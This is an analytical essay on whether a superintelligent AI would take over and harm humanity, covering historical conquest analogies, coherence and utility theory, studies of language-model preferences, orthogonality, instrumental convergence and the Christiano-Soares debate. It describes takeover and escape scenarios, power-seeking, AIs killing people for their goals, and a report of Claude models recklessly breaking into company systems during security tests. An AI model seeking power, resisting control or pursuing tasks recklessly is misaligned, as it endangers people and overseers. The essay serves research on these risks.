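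Someone who chooses her moves in rock-paper-scissors by secretly rolling a die will, on average, win as often as she loses, even against a superintelligence. Most conflicts don't offer such a safe option, and having many players doesn't always help the weaker ones. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then often break them. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and scored more than twice the human average. Its opponents outnumbered it but were also competing with one another.

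Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of capable AI agents, many of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might make a deal among themselves. Kraus thinks that even imperfect control might prevent this. Much depends on how different the agents are, because a trick that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy.

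Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, raise a more radical objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that no computer could equal human intelligence, let alone use it to rule. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They claim that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that a computer could run, because it is chaotic, never settles into a stable state, and keeps changing its boundary with its surroundings.

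A recent restatement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), adds that the behaviour of people and institutions is not ergodic. A process is ergodic if one long record of it shows all its typical behaviour, as a long series of dice rolls does. A country's history is not ergodic, because the next century may contain things that no earlier one did.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows at most a practical impossibility with today's mathematics. The restatement also lists dialogue among the abilities that no program can reproduce, but programs now win arguments with champion debaters, which weakens that claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that computers can partly emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast does. A partial model may be enough for a ruler, since every emperor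 so far has ruled without a complete one.

### Cortés and his allies

People have often taken power over others without being able to predict them well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Conquerors with a much smaller lead are a better test, because in that comparison the machine has modern weapons from the start, which leaves out the question of how quickly it could build them.

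The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that cases like Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs show how a small group with modest advantages in technology and cunning can take over a large region. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He had steel, horses and guns, but not much foresight. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men, but the city fell in 1521.

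But tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities helped the Spaniards take the city, for reasons of their own. Smallpox also reached the capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. Cortés hadn't planned the epidemic and wouldn't have known how to.

Cortés's allies are evidence for both sides. A united Mexico would probably have beaten him, as the argument about many players suggests, but Mexico was divided, and he won by joining an existing conflict. An AI might likewise find companies or governments that wanted its help against their rivals. The role of disease in the conquest is harder to apply to AI. The machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's story starts a plague on purpose, and it must first gain access to laboratories to do so.

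Disease can't explain every conquest. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with roughly a thousand men and no help from an epidemic. But Portugal's power in Asia rested on ships and forts and seldom reached far inland. Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico eight years earlier, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

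Cortés had another advantage that an AI would lack at first. The Aztecs couldn't attack Cuba or Spain, and ships kept bringing him men and supplies. An AI would start out on computers its opponents owned, using electricity they could cut off, unless it had already copied itself somewhere safer.

Governing the conquered land was even harder. In 1542 the king of Spain issued laws to limit the colonists' power over native people. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws, and the king gave up one of the main provisions. An AI that needed people to run its mines and power stations would have similar trouble getting them to obey, though an AI with robots to do that work wouldn't need their obedience.

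## Rationality unlike that of humans

The conquerors of Peru also fought one another. Francisco Pizarro, who led the conquest, died in 1541 at the hands of men whose leader his brother had executed. In the scenarios, a superintelligence has no such weaknesses, and writers often call it perfectly rational. That can mean any of four things:

- Free of known biases: it doesn't make the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people, such as overestimating dramatic risks.
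- Coherent: its preferences and beliefs don't contradict one another from one choice to the next.
- Devoted to one fixed goal: it judges everything by how well it serves a single aim, which never changes.
- Without emotion: it doesn't feel fear, anger or affection, and nothing like them affects its choices.

Having no emotions, pursuing a single goal, not repeating mistakes and choosing consistently are separate traits. None of them implies any of the others, though people tend to imagine them together. The Go program KataGo has no emotions and tries only to win, yet people could beat it repeatedly with the same trick. Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick* has a single goal, and he has it because he hates the whale. A miser may care only about money and still accept a bet on Monday that he would refuse on Tuesday.

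A woman may greatly overestimate the danger of flying but consistently balance money, music and time with her friends. She is coherent, although she is biased and has several aims and plenty of feelings. A forecaster with no detectable bias can be just as emotional and may have contradictory tastes in food. A random-number generator feels nothing, but it has no goal and its choices follow no order.

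Losing emotion doesn't necessarily improve decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had dulled their feelings but left their intelligence intact. One spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment.

### Putting a number on what you want

Most of the theoretical debate is about coherence. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe a person's choices as if she were maximising a single quantity, called utility. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a trip to Rome and a 30% chance of staying at home. It has four axioms:

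- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that she gets the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

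Her preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function U such that she prefers X to Y if and only if

E[U(X)] > E[U(Y)],

where E is the average weighted by probability. Economists call such a person an expected-utility maximiser, although she doesn't have to do any sums.

A person's choices determine her utilities for different outcomes. Say a trip to Rome has a utility of 1 and staying at home has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Lisbon and a 70% chance of Rome, staying at home otherwise, then Lisbon has a utility of 0.7. She must then prefer an even chance of Rome or Lisbon, with an expected utility of 0.85, to an 80% chance of Rome, with an expected utility of 0.8.

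Real people often break the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain million means that

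0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million),

while the other choice means the exact opposite. No utility function fits both.

The usual argument for expecting an AI to be more coherent than humans is that incoherent preferences lead an agent to waste resources. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example of what philosophers call a money pump. A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a cent to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves her with the slice she started with and one cent less. If she would pay a cent for every swap, a hundred rounds would cost her $3.

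Incoherent beliefs can cost money too. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one that wins a dollar on tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and is certain to get back $1.

Yudkowsky extends the argument to things that people hate to put a price on, such as lives. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten machines, he could have saved 29 more lives with the same money. An administrator who never misses a chance to save more lives with the same money will act as if he puts a consistent price on a life, even if the idea appals him.

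In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this reasoning to predict that AIs able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. A published talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), uses the example of a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. The program has to decide when to play each game, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. On this view, a clever enough machine would notice that its contradictions were wasting resources and remove them.

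### Does an advanced AI have to be coherent?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a plan that is worse by its own lights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. The argument about the coin restricts beliefs but not preferences, and another theorem assumes that preferences are complete.

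Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so you have what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, because the album would have to be worth the same as the egg and also the same as the egg plus a dollar.

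A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting you to swap the egg for the album, since you don't prefer either, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. You would have lost a dollar, but your preferences didn't force you to accept both swaps. You can protect yourself by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent that knows in advance what trades are coming can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. The economists Karni and Vierø quote their remark that it might be "more realistic" to allow for such gaps.

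In reply, *Why Not Subagents?* gives an argument by Soares that an agent with gaps would tend to fill them. We can think of such an agent as a committee whose members, Ann and Ben, can each veto any trade. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two trades they are offered. One would gain Ann 10 points and cost Ben 1, and the other would do the reverse. If they wait until tomorrow, one of them will veto whichever trade comes up. If they agree today to accept either, each can expect to gain

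0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points.

After enough agreements like this, the committee acts like a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of its members' points.

An agent with incomplete preferences can have good reason to fill some of the gaps, but it has to see the opportunity in time and be able to bind itself. Its designers might also prevent it from filling them. Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AIs incomplete preferences so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* challenged him to describe a highly intelligent and useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem very dumb. Organisations that need unanimous agreement might qualify, since some are quite powerful, though they miss many good trades.

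Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) points out that we can describe any behaviour at all as maximising some utility function. For any system, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour gets the highest possible score under some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises one that rewards twitching. A customer who keeps swapping pizza slices is also coherent if she values the whole sequence of swaps and not just the slice she ends up with. So even if we can describe a machine as an expected-utility maximiser, that doesn't show it has goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

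Katja Grace accepts this in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who flies abroad and back has paid a lot of money to end up where she started, but she doesn't feel cheated. Grace replies that the pressure towards coherence acts on the preferences an agent actually has. If the agent cares about results and its contradictions prevent some of them, it has a reason to change. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

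These replies still need a reason to think that an AI will care about results, and the way developers train AI may provide one. In reinforcement learning, they reward a system for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A system that keeps returning to where it started gets less reward, so training tends to remove the habit. This is a much better argument than the theorems for expecting AIs to pursue goals, but it depends on how people build them. It also doesn't show that the goals will stay the same from one task to the next.

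Finally, perfect coherence takes too much computation. The hospital's budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, like finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impractical to compute, but replies that we wouldn't be able to see the remaining contradictions, so a powerful AI would look coherent to us.

That reply restates the efficiency argument, and the Go results are a reason to doubt it. But the difficulty of perfect coherence doesn't rule out a machine that is much more coherent than people. For example, an administrator can get close to the best budget by funding purchases in order of cost per life saved, lowest first, until the money runs out.

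### What language models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent existing AIs are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, because models sometimes choose whichever option comes first.

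They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the bracket is 0, the chance is 50%, and if it is 2, the chance is about 98%.

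Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of the pizza customer, in under 1% of sampled triples, whereas a model that answered by tossing a coin would have them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes, as the theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

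Coherent preferences can still be terrible. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this.

Other researchers doubt that the preferences are as stable as this suggests. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that the cultural preferences of leading models varied greatly with the question's format. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on 100 series of statements, changing each statement step by step, and found the models less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. There were signs that small models could be more coherent than the larger models used to train them.

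Some newer results support the original finding. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested what models choose when they have to act, instead of asking what they prefer, and again found that more capable models were more coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices in each of four areas, including religion and animals. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

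But the same paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior. The gap matters because a preference that doesn't affect what a machine does can't lead it to take over anything. The result also fits Mazeika and colleagues' figure of 60% for open questions, well below the accuracy of their utilities in choices between two options.

Models do worse when they have to give numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) asked six models to judge a particular person's preferences, such as how much she would pay for a flight or an apartment. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they don't directly test the models' own. But an AI agent that books travel for people has to make such judgements, and it could lose their money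 by making the same kind of mistake as the pizza customer.

### Are cleverer minds messier?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, suspects that intelligence makes behaviour less coherent. He observes that people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet are "a hot mess" of changing aims and self-defeating habits. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested the idea with help from scientists he knew. Four of them drew up lists of animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well they could explain each one's behaviour by a single fixed set of goals. Within each category, the more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent.

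Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several problems with it. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complicated behaviour for incoherence. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique of later work, added that his question mixed at least two ideas of coherence.

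Even if the pattern is real, a messy mind can be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its capability by the share of that capability it uses coherently. A mind ten times as capable as another and half as coherent would still be five times as effective. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objects that an agent doesn't need to be perfectly coherent to harm weaker ones. Google is surely less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it isn't less powerful.

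A later study replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias, because it always makes the same mistake. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, because its answers average 10. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. If an AI were steadily pursuing the wrong goal, most of its error should be bias.

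The experiments covered three leading models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain this, because when a model answered the same science question many times, its longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

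Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias (consistent error) shrank much faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

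Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. According to the LessWrong critique, their definition of incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model goes wrong. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be more than 99.9999% incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. This is a strong objection, because a machine that carries out its plans almost perfectly could be very dangerous whatever kind of errors it still makes.

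The tests also had known right answers, and the researchers didn't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing. They acknowledge that when training does reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Takeover scenarios are about that situation, so the results are better evidence about accidents than about takeovers.

Averaging several independent answers also reduces the variance, dividing it by the number of answers. An AI can do this with a multiple-choice question, but it can't send an email 32 times and average the consequences. It could still compare 32 drafts before sending one.

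### Human errors and new ones

Language models learn from human writing, and some early ones picked up human errors. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave models trick questions like the one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. As models grew larger, they made the same mistakes as people more often, until ChatGPT, which answered most of the questions correctly.

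Another human tendency has grown with size. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. In larger models, the answers fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's answers usually do:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay).

This kind of discounting can make someone change her mind merely because time has passed. If k is 0.1 per month, she prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which is worth only about $938 to her. But if both payments are two years further away, they are worth about $294 and $375, so she would rather wait for the larger one. After two years, she will regret having agreed to wait. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices like this. If they would, then models' preferences about timing can remain inconsistent even as their other preferences become more coherent.

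A coherent agent can be cautious about risk. If a second million dollars is worth less to an agent than the first, it should refuse to stake the first on a coin toss to win the second. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Buchanan and Foster in which every model tested avoided risk in economic choices, though some did so much more than others.

The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot can add biases that people don't have. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models were more reluctant than people to recommend acting over doing nothing. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the question asked about doing something or avoiding it. Both biases seemed to come from the chatbot training. So far, Bostrom seems to have been right when he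 suggested in 2003 that artificial minds would avoid some human biases and make mistakes of their own.

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a person, we would call this wishful thinking. Anthropic didn't find that reinforcement learning encourages it, even though a model that talks itself out of its doubts would be more likely to finish the task. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during Anthropic's training runs, and it has generally declined in newer models.

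We know least about emotion. Nobody can yet tell whether a language model feels anything, but in 2023 Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more prejudiced answers after a prompt designed to make it anxious. A machine that has learned from human writing may therefore behave as though it had moods.

Of the four kinds of inhuman rationality, coherence has the most evidence, at least in simple choices, and it seems to improve with capability. How free models are from bias depends on the bias. Training on human text tends to make them biased, and later training removes some errors while adding others. There is very little evidence that models have a single fixed goal. Reinforcement learning rewards them for sticking to a task, but developers train the same model on thousands of different tasks, and users give it a new one with each request.

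## Indifference to human lives

A machine with many changing aims may treat people well or badly, depending on how much weight it gives their lives. "It doesn't care about us" can describe several attitudes, and writers don't always distinguish them. Suppose an engineer wants to build a reservoir in a valley where there is a village.

- Indifference: she floods the valley on schedule, because the villagers don't enter into her plans.
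- Hostility: she wants the villagers dead and would drown them even if it delayed the reservoir.
- Slight concern: she pays for buses to move them out, but wouldn't give up the reservoir for their sake.
- Concern for totals: she floods the valley with the villagers in it if the water will save more lives downstream.

The paperclip maximiser and the machine that dismantles the solar system to solve a maths problem are indifferent to human lives. Hostile machines appear mostly in films. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) called the "robot rebellion" science fiction and said the more likely danger was that AIs would have other uses for scarce resources that people need to live. In some scenarios, machines take over but care slightly about people and leave them a reserve. The hopeful scenarios, in which AI ends ageing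 and disease, need a machine that cares about people or obeys people who care about others.

In some scenarios, a benevolent machine kills or threatens individuals for the sake of a larger good, as in the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk. Other machines can appear to trade some lives for others when they are indifferent to lives altogether. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Cancer kills someone every 3.5 seconds, so a machine that considered only the number of lives lost would accept experiments that killed a million people if they brought the cure forward by more than 41 days. But fatal tumours in eight billion people would kill as many people as cancer does in nearly 900 years, a loss that Russell's machine ignores because it considers only the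 time until the cure.

An AI that sincerely cares about total wellbeing may be no safer. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered a pleasure-maximising machine that might convert all matter, including people, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. He suggested keeping our own galaxy for humans, which would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in 100 billion. A strict maximiser would refuse even that small loss.

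### From indifference to extinction

The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone has four premises:

- Goals: intelligence doesn't fix what a mind wants, so a superintelligence need not value people.
- Training: present methods won't reliably make an AI care about people.
- Resources: almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, matter and computing power.
- Conflict: people use some of those resources, consist of usable matter themselves, and might try to stop the machine.

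Yudkowsky's remark about atoms and paperclips is a short version of this argument. His original 2008 wording begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The argument also assumes that the machine has enough power to act on its goals, since an indifferent machine without such power, such as a pocket calculator, is not a threat.

### Would a perfect reasoner see that killing is wrong?

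Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a programmer can make a chess program search for the quickest way to lose by changing a plus sign to a minus, and it will search just as well. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

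Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are objectively true, can reply that a mind that reasons far better than we do should discover those truths, just as it discovers theorems. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical ones are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share values, whatever the designers wanted. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

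Bostrom answers that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to see moral truths or be moved by them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

To get from knowing what is right to doing it, the realist also needs internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but the true share is probably lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

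Dung argues that even if internalism were true, it wouldn't protect anyone. Some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can discuss ethics fluently and feel no pull to act on it. An internalist says that such people use moral words without making genuine moral judgements. The internalist would say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this wouldn't prevent the deaths.

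A better objection is that a superintelligence indifferent to human lives is unlikely, even if it is possible. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning about everything else depend on each other, so an AI that became generally intelligent would normally acquire moral abilities too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related point about animals, which learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so their intelligence involves values from the start. But intelligence can involve values without any concern for human lives, as a shark's does.

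In reinforcement learning, developers can train much the same program towards almost any reward. One program earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Dung takes such cases as evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in current AI, but leaves open whether developers could train a *general* intelligence on any reward they chose. Nobody has yet produced one by rewarding a program for making paperclips, and the most general models all began by learning from human writing.

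The orthogonality thesis therefore looks right as a claim about which minds are possible. Even Caplan, who rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis does not imply anything about how often developers would build an indifferent mind. A machine that did find the moral truth might still not spare us, since the truth might be that only total wellbeing matters.

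### What training puts in

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that models trained on human writing absorb human values and ways of thinking. Their failures so far have been easy to understand and don't reflect the "strange alien purposes" that the book predicts. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them talking, and in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved like a jealous girlfriend.

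The opposing evidence comes mostly from simpler systems. Developers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and collected keys. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a language model would make mistakes this crude. Thorstad put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, which refused to give anyone tumours and explained that its aim would be to save lives "efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm".

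The conversation shows that GPT-4o understands what people mean by "cure cancer". It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could give people tumours, because a model can understand a goal without sharing it. Human writing also contains the thoughts of torturers, and a model trained on all of it can imitate them as well as it imitates nurses. Developers therefore have to choose which character the model adopts and make sure it keeps that character.

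Thorstad has a stronger point about how badly misaligned the AI would have to be. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but that wouldn't make it deadly. The argument depends on an AI that gives human survival far too little weight, or gives something else so much that it outweighs everything. Showing that training is imperfect doesn't show that it fails this badly. MIRI considers it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who love ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and change course. Testing would help only if it revealed the fault before the AI became powerful, and nobody knows whether it will.

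### Do most goals call for taking everything?

The premise about resources is part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as survival, better technology, resources, and protection against anyone changing their goals. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then, if it has no better use for its resources, keep spending them on checking the count. Bostrom adds that people would be potential threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

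Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much this lets us predict. Suppose there are n possible outcomes and we have no idea which one an agent likes best. If a choice gives the agent its pick of k of them, the chance that its favourite is among them is

k / n.

If an agent must choose between a path that keeps six of ten outcomes open and one that keeps the other four open, it will take the first 60% of the time. If each path keeps five open, we can't predict which it will take. If seizing power would let the agent choose among 999 of 1,000 outcomes, and the alternative leads only to the last one, it will seize power 99.9% of the time. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but often predicts little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the kind that takeover scenarios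 describe.

Thorstad objects that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Instrumental convergence supports a prediction of catastrophe only if many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds no good argument that they would.

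This is right, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Concern for other people stops Thorstad from robbing the bank, and the argument already assumes that the AI lacks that concern. Instrumental convergence explains why an indifferent AI would probably not leave us alone, though it can't show that an AI would be ruthless. Even for an indifferent AI there are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if its technology is poor or it has rivals as strong as itself.

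### The price of sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because space is so large. In 2024 Yudkowsky replied with a calculation. If the machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, how much energy would it lose by leaving a hole so that light could still reach us? Earth has a radius r of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of 149.6 million kilometres. It blocks a disc of area πr², and the sunlight at that distance spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is

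πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10),

or one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Humans also can't count on being able to buy sunlight from a superintelligence. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and its neighbour needs 50. Trade cuts this to 25 hours for the first and 45 for the second. But Ricardo showed only that trading with a neighbour can be better than leaving it alone, not that it is better than taking its land. Humans who could still trade might also earn too little to live on. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but many no longer earned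 the cost of their hay.

The calculation shows that an AI with no interest in us would have no more reason to give up a two-billionth of its energy than half of it. It doesn't show whether the AI would have some interest in us. The analogy with Arnault is awkward here because, as readers pointed out, he has given something like $100 million to charity, over a million times the price of the sunlight. One reply was that he didn't give it to you, and that humanity would be only one of many things a machine might choose to support. But humanity has a better claim to attention than a random stranger, since we already exist and would have built the machine.

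### Would a little kindness be enough?

In a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case that a superintelligent AI might spare humanity. He estimated that killing us would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing us would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month, while it industrialised without making Earth uninhabitable. A month out of ten billion years is about one part in 120 billion, so his range is reasonable if the AI values later resources almost as much as immediate ones.

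With so small a share of resources at stake, even a tiny preference for or against our survival would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals they will never see and on honouring gods that most other people don't believe in. Humans are the only minds of this kind we have observed, and Christiano thinks they would give more than a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to demand anything. Since evolution was not directed at that result, he sees no reason to be confident that AI training would produce a million times less kindness, especially when developers reward models for treating people well.

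Soares mainly replies that getting an AI to care about us a tiny bit, in the right way, is almost as hard as getting it to care properly. An AI could "care" about people in many other ways. It might grant every wish, including those that ruin us. It might prefer an improved copy of humanity to the original, much as people who love nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. He also thinks an AI would have a reason to kill us that has little to do with sunlight, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

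Christiano answered that kindness is less delicate than this suggests. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else, and you don't need a complete theory of what is good for them to avoid murdering them. He added that guarding against a rival wouldn't take much effort, since a mature AI could watch humans using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares partly conceded, and put more weight on the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but change them to suit itself.

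Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He thought the most likely causes were wars between AIs, in which a few days could decide the winner, and attacks by AIs too weak to win without killing people. Being willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare people wouldn't stop an AI from killing them in either case, because sparing them would require giving up much more. Similarly, most people would rather chickens didn't suffer, but people kill more than seventy billion of them a year because they value the meat more.

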